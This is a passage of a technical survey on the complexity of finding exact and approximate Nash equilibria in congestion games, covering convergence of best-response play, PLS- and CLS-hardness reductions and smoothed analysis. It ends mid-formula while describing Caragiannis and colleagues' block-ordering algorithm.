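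Because latencies never fall as the load grows, a minimum-cost flow can use the links of each road in order. If k drivers use road e, that road's links add f_e(1) + … + f_e(k) to the flow's total, which is the road's contribution to Φ. The minimum-cost flow therefore minimises Φ over all states, so no single driver can lower Φ by switching. In the three-driver network of the first section, the minimum is 15, with two drivers on O–X–T and one on O–Y–T. The drivers reached this equilibrium in two switches.

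The method works because a cheapest flow never needs to split a unit between routes. If drivers have different origins and destinations, the problem involves several flows that share roads, and the cheapest solution may send half a driver along each of two routes. The method still works, however, if drivers share an origin but have different destinations, an extension that Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, credit to Ackermann and colleagues. One can reduce this case to the original by connecting each destination to a single new endpoint with a free link whose capacity is the number of drivers bound for that destination. *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (2015) identifies a wider class of symmetric games that can be solved in polynomial time, in which the constraints describing the strategies also guarantee whole-number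 solutions.

Players may need exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium even when an algorithm can compute one quickly. Ackermann and colleagues proved that some symmetric network games have starting states from which every sequence of best responses to an equilibrium is exponentially long. A central planner could still compute an equilibrium of such a game quickly and assign drivers their routes.

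The flow method also finds the lowest value of Φ over all states, but an equilibrium only has to be a state where no single player's switch lowers Φ. Bilò and colleagues show that finding the lowest value is NP-hard in general, even in symmetric games whose strategies contain at most three resources and in games where players have different strategy sets and each strategy contains at most two resources.

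### Randomised strategies

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium in which no player randomises, so finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one. Babichenko and Rubinstein gave evidence in 2021 that it is still hard, by showing that the problem is complete for CLS, the overlap of PLS and PPAD, in general congestion games. Their proof uses interactions among five players at a time, and it left open the case in which every strategy is a path in a network.

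Anagnostides and colleagues settled that case for linear latencies, even in networks with no directed cycles. They begin with games in which each player has two actions and each linked pair of players receives a common payoff that depends on both actions. They then turn each action into a route through the grid described above. Where the routes of two linked players cross, the players share a road, and its latency is higher when the payoff for that pair of actions is lower. Detours always take longer than the intended routes, so no player uses one with positive probability at an equilibrium, and the probabilities of the remaining routes give an equilibrium of the original game.

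CLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PLS-completeness, but it is still substantial, because Hubáček and Yogev showed that CLS contains hard problems if standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Stopping when the potential hardly falls

Local search can generally avoid long sequences of tiny improvements by ignoring them. Orlin, Punnen and Schulz (2004), in *Approximate Local Search in Combinatorial Optimization*, showed how to find a solution that no small change improves by more than a fraction ε. Their method takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε, provided that checking all small changes is fast. It rounds the values so that every improvement it accepts is reasonably large, and rounds them more finely as the solution improves.

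If each move in a congestion game must lower Φ by at least 1%, only about 1,400 moves are needed to bring Φ from a million down to 1. The state reached when no such move remains may not be an approximate equilibrium. As the first section explained, a player with a low cost could still reduce it by a large fraction while barely changing Φ.

The state does guarantee that players with high costs cannot cut them by a large fraction by switching. When Φ is 1,000 and no switch can lower it by 10 or more, no player with a cost of 20 or more can halve it, because that would lower both the player's cost and Φ by at least 10. Players with lower costs have no such guarantee. A smaller ε extends it to some of them, but the number of moves grows in proportion to 1/ε. Since costs in one game can differ by exponential factors, extending the guarantee to the players with the lowest costs can again take exponentially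 many moves.

Chien and Sinclair add that it would be strange for selfish players to follow such a rule. A driver would need to know the potential of the entire network, and might have to pass up a chance to halve their own cost because the saving was small compared with that potential.

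## When does a simple rule for who moves next reach an approximate equilibrium quickly?

In symmetric games, players can reach an approximate equilibrium quickly without knowing Φ. Chien and Sinclair let each player look only at their own cost and switch only if that saves more than a fraction ε of it. With ε = 0.1, such an ε-move is a ρ-move for a ρ of about 1.11. If several players have ε-moves, the one who can save the largest fraction of their cost goes first. In a symmetric game with n players, whole-number costs and bounded jump α, play then reaches a state with no ε-moves after at most

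(nα/ε) × ln(nC)

moves (rounded up), wherever it starts. C is an upper bound on any player's cost. The numbers of resources and strategies affect the bound only through C. When Chien and Sinclair presented this result in 2007, it was apparently the first to guarantee fast play in a class that includes games whose exact equilibria are PLS-complete to find.

### The copying argument

Play could be slow if players with low costs kept making moves that hardly change Φ while a player with a high cost waited. In a symmetric game, however, any strategy that a low-cost player would switch to is also available to the high-cost player.

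Suppose player u's move takes the game from state S to state S′. If any other player v had adopted u's new strategy instead, v would have paid at most α·c_u(S′). On a resource that u joins, v would have been the extra user in u's place and paid no more than u does. On a resource that u keeps using, v might have been an additional user alongside u, but one extra user raises the latency by at most a factor of α.

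The rule chose u because no one could save a larger fraction of their cost. Copying u would therefore have left v with at least as large a share of their old cost as u's move left u:

α·c_u(S′)/c_v(S) ≥ c_u(S′)/c_u(S), and so c_v(S) ≤ α·c_u(S).

The mover's cost is therefore at least 1/α of the highest cost in the game. This holds even if copying u would not have been an ε-move for v, because u's own saving was larger than ε.

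In the three-driver network of the first section, A and C both start with a delay of 9. Switching to O–X–T would reduce C's delay to 8 and A's to 6, so A goes first. C's delay would be higher because A already drives O–X and would remain one of two users, at a latency of 3, while C would be the third, at a latency of 5. The latency on X–T would be 3 for either of them. A's switch alone leads to an exact equilibrium, but it took two switches to reach one when C went first.

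The sum of the players' costs is at least Φ and at most n times the highest cost, so Φ is at most nα·c_u(S). The move lowers Φ by more than ε·c_u(S), which is at least a fraction ε/(αn) of Φ. Since Φ starts at nC or less and cannot fall below 1, the bound follows.

With n = 100, α = 2 and ε = 0.1, each move lowers Φ by at least 1/2,000 of its value. If nC is a million, the players make at most 2,000 × ln(1,000,000), or about 27,600, moves. Halving ε doubles this bound. Multiplying every cost by a million also doubles it, whereas the nmL bound from the first section would grow a millionfold.

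Chien and Sinclair note that the ratio between the highest and lowest possible values of Φ can replace nC in the logarithm. In their symmetric version of the clause game, with α = 2, this ratio is at most 3. With 100 players and ε = 0.1, reaching an approximate equilibrium then takes at most about 2,200 moves, although every sequence of improving moves to an exact equilibrium may be exponentially long.

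### Changing the order of moves

The same bound holds if the player with the largest absolute saving goes first. Any player v who has an ε-move could save at least ε·c_v(S), and the mover u saves no less. If v has no ε-move, then copying u would have saved v too little, which means that

(1 − ε)·c_v(S) ≤ α·c_u(S′) < α(1 − ε)·c_u(S).

In that case v's cost is less than α times u's. Either way, Φ falls by at least ε/α times v's cost, and v can be the player with the highest cost.

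Another rule chooses the player with the highest current cost among those who have ε-moves. Any player with a higher cost than the mover then has no ε-move, so the inequality above applies to them and the bound is again unchanged.

These rules all need somebody to compare the players. Chien and Sinclair also drop that requirement and let an adversary decide whose turn it is, even in response to what has happened so far. A player whose turn comes makes an ε-move if they have one and otherwise does nothing. The only condition is that every player gets a turn within any T consecutive steps. Play then ends after at most

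(n(α + 1)/(ε(1 − ε))) × ln(nC) × T

steps. If the hundred players of the earlier example take turns in a fixed order, T is 100 and the bound is about 4.6 million steps. Many of these may be turns on which nobody moves.

To prove this, Chien and Sinclair follow the player h with the highest cost, H, at the start of a stretch of T steps. H is at least Φ/n. If h has an ε-move when their turn comes, Φ falls by at least εH in total. The move lowers Φ by more than ε times h's current cost, and if that cost has dropped below H by then, Φ has already fallen by at least ε times the drop, by the lemma about waiting players from the second section.

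If h has no ε-move at that point, copying any other player's strategy would lower h's cost too little to count as one, so every other player's cost must be at least (1 − ε)/α times h's current cost. The last player to move before h's turn had at least this cost before moving, so its move lowered Φ by at least ε times this amount. This is a large fall if h's cost is still close to H. If h's cost is now much lower, the lemma again gives a large fall in Φ.

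The least favourable case lies in between. With α = 2 and ε = 0.1, it occurs when h's cost has dropped to 69% of H, and by both arguments Φ has then fallen by at least 3.1% of H. If nobody moves before h's turn, the first player to move afterwards has a high enough cost to lower Φ by at least this much. If nobody moves during the whole stretch, every player has had a turn and declined to move, so the state is an approximate equilibrium.

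This theorem does not imply the earlier ones, because a rule that favours the largest saving may never give some players a turn. In *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*, Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues use the same condition on turns to bound the total cost that players reach when their strategy sets differ.

### Moving at the same time

Chien and Sinclair left open what happens when all players move at once. Simultaneous moves can overshoot, as when many drivers notice the same quiet road and fill it. *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) studies a rule for symmetric games in which players copy one another. In each round, every player picks another player at random and calculates what fraction of their current cost they would save by switching to that player's strategy. If the saving is large enough, they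 switch with a probability proportional to that fraction.

To prevent overshooting, the rule divides this probability by d, a measure of how steeply latencies rise. For polynomials with positive coefficients, d can be the degree. Without the division, players leaving a road of constant latency for one with latency x^d could overshoot the balance between the two roads by a factor of about d.

The players soon reach a state in which all but a fraction δ of them have costs within a fraction ε of the average. The expected number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the ratio between the highest and lowest potential. This state may not be an approximate equilibrium, because a few players can have very high costs and nobody can discover unused strategies. The paper therefore also proposes that players occasionally try strategies at random, which leads to an exact equilibrium in the long run.

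Simultaneous play can also lead to mixed equilibria. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) gives a learning method in which all players adjust their randomised strategies at once, using only the costs and loads of the resources they chose. If latencies strictly increase with load, then after t rounds no player can expect to save more than order 1/t^(1/3) by switching strategy.

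### Patient and impatient players

One driver may switch routes to save 0.1% of their travel time while another won't bother for less than 10%. Chien and Sinclair give each player i a tolerance ε_i, and again let the player with the largest relative saving go first among those willing to move. They prove that, for any ε > 0, there are at most

(nα/(ε(1 − ε_max))) × ln(nC)

times at which any player with a tolerance of ε or more is able to move, where ε_max is the highest tolerance in the game.

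Suppose that 99 of the hundred players have a tolerance of 0.001 and one has a tolerance of 0.1, with α and nC as before. Together the players make at most about 3.07 million moves, but the player with the higher tolerance makes at most about 30,700. That player's limit would stay the same even if the other 99 moved for any saving at all, though the total number of moves could then be exponential.

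This is because whenever the patient player can move, the largest available saving is more than 10% of the mover's cost, so the move lowers Φ substantially even if an impatient player makes it. The factor 1 − ε_max appears because the player with the highest cost may be too patient to copy the mover. Chien and Sinclair suspect that a better proof could remove this factor.

The result also holds when the player with the largest absolute saving moves next, but it can fail when the player with the highest cost does. An impatient player with a high cost could then keep making tiny improvements while a patient player with a lower cost waits to make a large one.

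Limiting how often a patient player can move does not limit how late their last move comes. To show this, Chien and Sinclair add a patient player P to the clause game of the previous section. They use the version where each resource of a clause with weight w costs w for one or two users and 2w for three. The other players will move for any saving. P can use either a private resource or both resources of every clause.

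In the five-variable example, P's tolerance is 0.1 and the private resource costs 31. Using both resources of a clause costs P three times the clause's weight. If the clause is failing, P would be the fourth user of one of its resources, which adds a surcharge of 2. The weights 3, 2 and 4 add up to 9, so the alternative to the private resource costs 27 plus any surcharges.

| State | Failing clauses | Cost of P's alternative |
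|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 31 |
| V1 has switched | 1 | 29 |
| V2 has switched | 1 | 29 |
| V1 has switched back | 0 | 27 |

P moves only if the alternative costs less than 0.9 × 31 = 27.9, so P must wait until the others have reached their equilibrium. In larger games some clauses may still fail at that equilibrium, and the construction omits their surcharge. If the others start exponentially many moves from any equilibrium, P's first opportunity to move comes only after exponentially many moves.

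### Symmetry in disguise

The copying argument relies on symmetry because v must have been able to adopt u's new strategy. If the two players had different strategy sets, v might be stuck with a high cost while u kept making improvements that v could not copy. Chakraborty and Khanna (2009), in *Nash Dynamics in Constant Player and Bounded Jump Congestion Games*, showed that bounded jumps alone do not prevent exponentially long sequences of large improvements. They also proved that when the number of players is fixed, large improvements lead to an approximate equilibrium in polynomially many moves, regardless of the order in which players move.

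Giving all players the same list of strategies is not enough either, because the marker resources of the previous section can make any game formally symmetric. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays*, by Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues, gives a version of this construction that preserves approximate equilibria. Each marker is free for a single user but costs every user D/(1 − ε) if two or more use it, where D is larger than any player's possible cost in the original game.

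If two players share a marker, each therefore has an ε-move, since switching to an unused marker would bring that player's cost below D. So every approximate equilibrium of the symmetric game yields one of the original game. If Chien and Sinclair's theorem held for all symmetric games, it would hold for all congestion games.

The bounded jump condition excludes these markers because their cost jumps from zero to a large amount. A marker that satisfies the condition and still deters a second user must already have a high cost for the first. This is largely why V1's first switch in the five-variable example saves all of V1's cost in the original game but only about 9% in Chien and Sinclair's symmetric version. With ε = 0.1, V1 would not switch in the symmetric version.

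Chien and Sinclair regard bounded jumps as a stronger form of symmetry, in which no player can lock others out of a resource by occupying it. This interpretation depends on latencies being non-negative. Magniez and colleagues show that if latencies may also be negative, two resources with bounded jumps can together produce an unbounded one. They combine a resource whose latency rises from 200 to 400 with one whose latency rises from −200 to −100. Each latency changes by only a factor of 2, but the total latency for a player who uses both resources jumps from 0 to 300. Finding an approximate equilibrium is therefore PLS-complete in symmetric games that contain resources with positive and negative latencies, even if all jumps are bounded.

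If all latencies are negative, as when sellers divide the value of the markets they enter, polynomially many moves are again enough. The proof is harder because a resource that nobody uses contributes to the potential but not to any player's cost.

### A few unbounded jumps

Chien and Sinclair prove that if k resources have arbitrary jumps and the rest satisfy the bounded jump condition, the number of moves is at most the original bound raised to the power 2^k. In the hundred-player example, where the original bound is about 27,600 moves, one such resource raises it to about 760 million, and two raise it to about 6 × 10^17. For any fixed k, the bound is still polynomial in n, α, 1/ε and ln(nC), and it also extends to the other move orders, including the adversary's.

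If there is one exceptional resource, copying can fail only when the mover already uses that resource and keeps it. A player who isn't using it and copies the mover would then be an additional user, and might face an enormous latency. If the mover is instead joining the resource, the other player could have joined in the mover's place at the same latency.

While the only players moving are users of the exceptional resource who keep using it, its load stays the same. These players are effectively playing a smaller symmetric game with bounded jumps, which must end within the original bound. The next move in the full game must be one that any player could have copied, and it lowers Φ by the usual fraction. At most about 27,600 such moves can occur, each preceded by at most about as many moves in the smaller game, which is why the bound is squared. With more exceptional resources, the proof nests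 these smaller games inside one another according to which exceptional resources the players use.

The extension allows for a fixed number of classes of players, each with its own set of strategies. Each class can have a marker whose delay is low for as many users as the class has members and very high for one more. Since each strategy contains only one marker, the exponent in the bound grows in proportion to the number of classes, k, instead of doubling with each new class. But if each of the hundred players needs their own marker, the exponent is still around 100, which is far too large for the bound to be useful. Chien and Sinclair asked whether a better bound was possible for any number of exceptional resources, which would have covered every congestion game. Awerbuch and colleagues report that Skopalik and Vöcking then found games with different strategy sets in which some states are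 exponentially many moves away from every approximate equilibrium, even though all jumps are bounded.

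## How hard is an approximate equilibrium to find when players have different strategies?

When players have different strategy sets, an approximate equilibrium is in general no easier to find than an exact one. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008) proved in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable factor ρ greater than 1. This includes constants such as 1.01 and 1,000, as well as factors that grow with the size of the game.

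The theorem needs a new proof because Fabrikant and colleagues' translation from clauses to resources does not work for approximate equilibria. Scheder and Tantow illustrate the problem with a small example that has two variables, X and Y. A clause is now a list of literals, each a variable or its negation, and it fails when all its literals are false.

| Clause | Weight |
|---|---|
| not Y | 8 |
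| X | 2 |
| not X | 2 |
| X or Y | 1 |

Each variable is a player who pays the weights of the failing clauses that contain it. If X and Y are both false, the clauses "X" and "X or Y" fail, so X pays 3. Switching X to true would make "not X" fail instead, at a cost of 2. Y pays 1 and would pay 8 after switching. No player can cut their cost by a factor of more than 1.5, so the state is a 2-approximate equilibrium. But it is not a local optimum of the logic problem, because switching X lowers the total weight of the failing clauses from 3 to 2. An algorithm for 2-approximate equilibria could therefore return this state without solving the logic problem.

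### A proof with lexicographic weights

Scheder and Tantow avoid such near-ties by starting from a different logic problem. Its clauses have at most four literals and carry the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each clause outweighs all the lighter ones together. These weights are called lexicographic because the heaviest clause on which two assignments differ decides which is better, just as the first letter on which two words differ decides their order in a dictionary. Replacing the powers of 2 with powers of any larger number therefore does not change which flips are improvements, and Scheder and Tantow use powers of 1 + ρ.

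Each variable is a player with two strategies, "true" and "false", and each of the m clauses, numbered from 0 to m − 1, is a resource. A player uses exactly the clauses in which their current value makes their own literal false. For example, player X uses every clause that contains "not X" when set to true. Clause j has cost 0 if at least one of its literals is true. If all of them are false, every player in the clause uses it, and each has a cost of (1 + ρ)^j from it.

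Now suppose that flipping player u's variable improves the assignment, and let j be the heaviest clause whose truth value the flip changes. Since the flip is an improvement, clause j must be unsatisfied before it and satisfied after it. Player u's cost before the flip is therefore at least (1 + ρ)^j.

After the flip, u pays only for failing clauses in which u's new value makes u's literal false. Before the flip that literal was true, so each of these clauses held. The flip has changed all of them, which means that they are all lighter than clause j. Player u's new cost is therefore at most

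1 + (1 + ρ) + (1 + ρ)² + … + (1 + ρ)^(j−1) = ((1 + ρ)^j − 1)/ρ,

which is less than 1/ρ of the old cost. Every improving flip is thus a ρ-move, and a state without ρ-moves is an assignment that no flip can improve. A fast method for finding ρ-approximate equilibria would also solve the logic problem quickly, and Scheder and Tantow prove that the logic problem is PLS-complete.

The potential Φ is again the total weight of the failing clauses, so every improving move in the game is an improving flip, and hence a ρ-move. Every ρ-approximate equilibrium of these games is therefore exact. The argument works even for very large factors such as ρ = 2^n, because the heaviest clause then has weight about 2^(nm), which is still short enough to write down, at roughly nm binary digits.

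### Four clauses with ρ = 2

With ρ = 2 the costs are powers of 3. The following formula has three variables, X, Y and Z.

| Number | Clause | Fails when | Cost per user when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X or Y or Z | all three are false | 27 |
| 2 | not X or Y | X is true and Y is false | 9 |
| 1 | not Y or Z | Y is true and Z is false | 3 |
| 0 | not X or not Z | X and Z are both true | 1 |

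At the start, all three variables are false, so all three players use clause 3 and each has a cost of 27. Y and Z also use other clauses, but each of those has a second literal that is true, so it adds no cost.

| Move | X | Y | Z | Mover's cost | Φ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | false | | 27 |
| X switches | true | false | false | 27 to 9 | 9 |
| Y switches | true | true | false | 9 to 3 | 3 |
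| Z switches | true | true | true | 3 to 1 | 1 |
| X switches back | false | true | true | 1 to 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three moves repairs one clause and breaks the next lighter one, which cuts the mover's cost by a factor of 3. The smallest possible improvement would come from a flip that repaired clause 3 and broke all the others. It would reduce the mover's cost from 27 to 9 + 3 + 1 = 13, a factor of about 2.08, which is still above ρ. With the original weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the same flip would reduce the cost only from 8 to 7.

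### Where the difficulty comes from

Lexicographic weights make some logic problems easier. To find the best possible assignment, one can go through the clauses from heaviest to lightest and keep each one that is compatible with those already kept. This is fast whenever checking compatibility is fast, as it is for clauses with two literals. Scheder and Tantow show that with four literals per clause, even a local optimum is hard to find. The case of three literals is open.

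Their proof starts from a problem called FLIP. An instance of FLIP is a logic circuit that turns a string of bits into a number, and the task is to find an input whose number no single bit flip can improve. Scheder and Tantow follow a technique by Mark Krentel and represent two copies of the circuit by variables, with an additional variable that marks one copy as active. The heaviest clauses require every gate of the active copy to compute correctly, and the next heaviest reward a good output from that copy. The active copy also computes the best neighbouring input, and lighter clauses require the idle copy to take this as its own input. The lightest clauses require the idle copy's gates to be correct too.

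Local search therefore prepares the idle copy step by step and then makes it active if its output is better. The clauses have four literals because each must relate a gate's output to its two inputs and also include the variable that marks the active copy.

In Krentel's version, the clauses that reward the same output bit in the two copies have equal weight. Making one heavier would favour one copy over the other, and local search could stop too early. Scheder and Tantow instead store the output in separate variables that both copies share. This alone would require two variables to change at once, so they add more variables so that the changes can happen one at a time.

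Skopalik and Vöcking's original proof, in *Inapproximability of Congestion Games* (2007), also starts from FLIP but builds the circuits directly out of players. They describe the resulting game as simulating a processor. Each gate is a player who chooses 0 or 1 and shares resources with the players who supply its inputs. The gate player's cost is far higher for the wrong output than for the right one. Gates nearer the inputs have larger costs at stake, so each gate adjusts to its inputs instead of influencing them.

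Because of this ordering, the output players' costs are too small to make the input players move, so the circuit cannot simply compute a better input and feed it back to the players who represent the input bits. Skopalik and Vöcking therefore add clock players, who have large costs and together represent a number that counts down. As they count, they cause input players to flip. Another player, the controller, works with several circuits to keep the number on the clock from falling below the value of the current input. The clock can then stop only when no flip would lower that value further. In states where this mechanism is not working properly, some player has an enormous cost, and none of these states is an equilibrium.

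### Which latencies the hardness covers

In Scheder and Tantow's first version of the game, a resource has zero latency until its last possible user arrives. Such step functions are not very realistic for roads, but a modified version has smooth latencies. Extra players with only one strategy fill the shorter clauses, so every clause has four users when it fails. Clause j with k users then has latency f(mk + j), where f grows by a factor of at least 1 + ρ whenever its argument rises by 1.

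Clauses that hold are no longer free, but they are cheap in comparison. With at most three users, the argument of f is at most 3m + (m − 1) = 4m − 1, while for a failing clause j it is 4m + j. Suppose a player makes an improving flip and clause j is the heaviest clause that changes. The player pays at least f(4m + j) before the flip. Afterwards, all the resources in the player's new strategy have smaller arguments, and no two of them have the same one. The new cost is therefore less than

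f(4m + j) × [1/(1 + ρ) + 1/(1 + ρ)² + …] = f(4m + j)/ρ.

The exponential function f(t) = (1 + ρ)^t grows fast enough. So does f(t) = t^d over the range that matters, if d is at least 5m × ln(1 + ρ). The latencies (mk + j)^d are then polynomials in the load k with non-negative coefficients. For the four-clause formula with ρ = 2, a degree of 22 is enough. The latency is then 19^22 when clause 3 fails, about 3.3 times the 18^22 when clause 2 fails. For a thousand clauses and the same ρ, the bound gives a degree of 5,494.

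Caragiannis and colleagues had already extended Skopalik and Vöcking's construction to polynomials of growing degree and to linear latencies with negative offsets. For example, 999,999x − 999,998 is 1 for one user and a million for two. The latency is never negative on a resource in use, but the offset lets it grow by an arbitrarily large factor when a second user joins. If no resource ever has more than two users, a line of this kind can match any pair of non-decreasing latency values. A polynomial without negative coefficients needs a high degree to make a similar jump. For instance, x^20 is 1 for one user and slightly more than a million for two.

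To use these lines, Caragiannis and colleagues had to remove all resources with three users from the original construction, including one in the gates. A NAND gate should output 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Skopalik and Vöcking enforced this with a resource that had no cost for two users and a high cost for three, a pattern no linear function can produce. The new version gives each gate player two ways of choosing 1, one with a high cost when the first input is 1 and the other with a high cost when the second input is 1. The player can therefore choose 1 and avoid the high cost unless both inputs are 1.

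| Proof | Latencies | Most users per resource | Strategies per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skopalik and Vöcking | step functions | 3 | grows with the game |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | linear with negative offsets; polynomials of growing degree | 2 | grows with the game |
| Scheder and Tantow | step functions; exponentials; polynomials of growing degree | 4 | 2 |

A player needs at least two strategies to have a choice, since a player with one strategy only adds a fixed load to some resources. Limiting the users per resource or the strategies per player to small constants therefore does not make the problem easy. All of these games have an equilibrium. In games where some players load resources more than others, even an approximate equilibrium may not exist, and *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* shows that deciding whether one exists is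 NP-complete.

None of the proofs covers latencies that are polynomials of constant degree d with non-negative coefficients, such as ax + b with a and b non-negative. For these, a fourth user can raise a latency by a factor of at most (4/3)^d. With d = 1, a clause with three users would have at least 75% of the latency it has when a fourth makes it fail, and with d = 3 at least 42%. If a player belongs to many clauses that hold but have three users, repairing one that fails would reduce their total latency by only a small fraction.

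That is a reason why this reduction fails, but another might succeed. Giannakopoulos (2024) writes in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* that no hardness result is known for approximate equilibria with constant-degree polynomial latencies, although finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete. He considers this gap one of the most important open problems in the field. Caragiannis and colleagues' algorithm finds approximate equilibria for these latencies in polynomial time, but only for sufficiently large approximation factors.

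### Slow play with bounded jumps

Scheder and Tantow's smooth games have very steep latencies. In the exponential version, each additional user multiplies the latency of a resource by (1 + ρ)^m, so no fixed α satisfies the bounded jump condition for all of these games. Skopalik and Vöcking show that play can also be slow with less steep latencies. For suitable constants ρ and α and any number of players n, they describe a game with bounded jump α in which some state is exponentially many moves away from every ρ-approximate equilibrium. The number of resources grows in proportion to n.

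No rule for choosing the next player can help from such a state, so Chien and Sinclair's theorem for symmetric games does not extend to all games with bounded jumps. But the result does not imply that every starting state is bad, and an algorithm can choose where the players start.

Chakraborty and Khanna examined how large ρ would have to be for bounded jumps to guarantee fast play. Their exponentially long sequences, mentioned in the previous section, consist of best responses that are all ρ-moves, and they exist for ρ up to α^(o(n/log n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than n/log n. Unlike Skopalik and Vöcking's result, theirs shows only that some sequences are long, and a better order of moves might still be fast.

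At the other extreme, n best responses are always enough to reach an approximate equilibrium with a factor of α^(2n). Each player makes one best response in turn. A player who has just moved cannot improve. Each later move by someone else worsens the ratio between that player's cost and the cost of an alternative by a factor of at most α², as the second section showed. Fewer than n moves follow, so the final ratio is below α^(2n). With 100 players and α = 2, the guaranteed factor is about 10^60, which is too large to be of practical use.

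If a game does not have bounded jumps, even predicting the outcome of play is hard. Skopalik and Vöcking proved that computing a ρ-approximate equilibrium that the players can reach from a given state by ρ-moves is PSPACE-complete. Scheder and Tantow proved a similar result for their simpler games, after adjusting the formula so that every flip changes the status of at least one clause. Without this adjustment, a player in the smooth version could make an improving move that only reduces the load on a heavy clause from three to two, which does not correspond to any improvement in the logic problem.

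### A fixed number of players

All these hard games need many players. When the number of players is fixed, Chakraborty and Khanna's theorem from the previous section bounds the length of any sequence of (1 + ε)-moves by a polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game's description.

An exact equilibrium is also easy to find in this case if the game lists all strategies explicitly. Three players with a thousand strategies each have a billion states, and in general the number of states is polynomial in the length of the lists, so a computer can check them all. The theorem matters when the game's description is much shorter than the list of strategies would be. In a road network, for example, the number of routes can be exponential in the number of roads. Chakraborty and Khanna cite a proof by Ackermann and Skopalik that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete even with three players. Accepting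 an approximate equilibrium makes this hard problem easy, which it does not do in games with many players.

The theorem bounds the number of steps, and each step requires finding a (1 + ε)-move or showing that none exists. Chakraborty and Khanna assume this can be done in polynomial time. It can in a road network, because a driver's best response is a shortest path under the current delays.

### Latencies with random noise

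The hard games also depend on very precise latencies. If the costs in Scheder and Tantow's first version are scaled so that the largest is 1, the lightest of a hundred clauses has a cost of 3^(−99) when ρ = 2, or about 6 × 10^(−48). A random error of one millionth in each latency would exceed the costs of all but the thirteen heaviest clauses.

Giannakopoulos makes this idea precise with smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced to explain why the simplex method is usually fast despite its exponential worst case. An adversary designs the game, and then random noise changes its numbers. In the basic model, the latency f_e(x) of each resource e at each load x is an independent random number between 0 and 1 whose probability density never exceeds φ. If φ = 1, every latency is uniformly distributed, so the adversary has no control over it. If φ = 1,000, the adversary can confine each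 latency to an interval of width 0.001. As φ grows, the model approaches the worst case.

For n players and m resources, the expected number of (1 + ε)-moves before play reaches a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium is at most

(1 + 1/ε) × φ × n²m²(m + 1) × ln(nm) + 1.

The proof first bounds the number of moves by the smallest latency in the game, c_min. Each move saves the mover more than a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of a cost that is at least c_min, and Φ falls by the amount saved. Since no latency exceeds 1, Φ starts no higher than nm. The players therefore make fewer than

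(1 + 1/ε) × nm/c_min

moves. This would complete the proof if the expected value of 1/c_min were small, but it is infinite. Even for a single latency drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, very small values are just common enough to make the average of the reciprocal diverge.

The second step caps the number of moves. Φ depends only on how many players use each resource, and it falls with every move, so no combination of loads can occur twice. Each of the m resources has between 0 and n users, so there are at most (n + 1)^m combinations. This cap is exponential, but it is enough to make the average small.

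This is because very small latencies are unlikely. The probability that 1/c_min exceeds a number z is at most φnm/z, so values of 1/c_min between z and 2z add at most 2z × φnm/z = 2φnm to its average, however large z is. The cap limits the number of these doubling ranges, which would otherwise be infinite, to about m × log₂(nm), since it takes only polynomially many doublings to reach an exponentially large number.

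With 100 players, 100 resources, ε = 0.1 and φ = 10, the bound is about 10^13 moves. This is far too many to be practical, but the cap alone would allow about 10^200. The bound holds for any starting state and any order of moves. It does not depend on the number of strategies, so it also applies to road networks.

In the basic model, independent noise can make a latency fall as the load rises. Giannakopoulos therefore also treats models that keep latencies non-decreasing. For step functions, the noise changes the heights of the steps but not the loads at which they occur. For polynomials of constant degree d, it changes only the nonzero coefficients. The expected number of moves for these polynomials is at most of order φn^(d+1)m³/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and ε can be arbitrarily small.

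These theorems do not provide a fast method for a particular game whose latencies are fixed. Adding noise and then letting the players move yields an approximate equilibrium of the altered game, but in the original game the same state may be far from an equilibrium for players whose costs consist of very small latencies. A change of 0.001 hardly matters to a latency around 0.5, but it can double a latency around 0.001 or almost eliminate it. In Scheder and Tantow's games, making the noise small enough to preserve every latency would require an exponentially large φ, and the bound grows in proportion to φ.

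The noise must also be independent across resources and loads. Measurement errors on different roads may come close to this, but delays caused by rain are not independent, because rain slows all the roads in a city at once. The bound is an average over the noise, so some draws can still lead to a very long sequence of moves. For exact equilibria, Giannakopoulos cites a polynomial bound of this kind only for a restricted class of games, a result he proved with Grosz and Melissourgos.

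## How does ordering the moves by players' costs lead to an approximate equilibrium?

Skopalik and Vöcking ended their 2007 slides by asking which reasonable assumptions about latencies would make approximate equilibria easy to find. Caragiannis and colleagues gave an answer in 2011. If every latency is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients and constant degree d, their algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium after polynomially many best responses, even when players have different strategy sets. The algorithm lets players with high costs move first, and once they have settled they never move again.

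The order matters because players can have very different amounts at stake. *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* (Caragiannis and Jiang, 2022) points out that letting players make any large enough improvement works well when they are similar, because each move then changes the potential by a comparable amount.

### Sorting the players into blocks

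The algorithm begins by computing each player's optimistic cost, the least that player could pay if nobody else were playing:

ℓ_u = the lowest value, over all of u's strategies, of the sum of f_e(1).

This number, ℓ_u, stays the same throughout play, and u's real cost can never be lower. With n players, a latency of degree d is at most n^d times its value for a single user, so u's optimistic strategy costs at most n^d × ℓ_u whatever the others do. Just after a best response, u's cost is therefore between ℓ_u and n^d × ℓ_u. With linear latencies and 100 players, the upper bound is 100 times the lower.

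Players with similar optimistic costs form a block. The upper boundary of block 1, b_1, is the highest optimistic cost in the game, and each further boundary is lower by the factor

b_i / b_(i+1) = 2^(d+1) × n^(2ψ+d+1),

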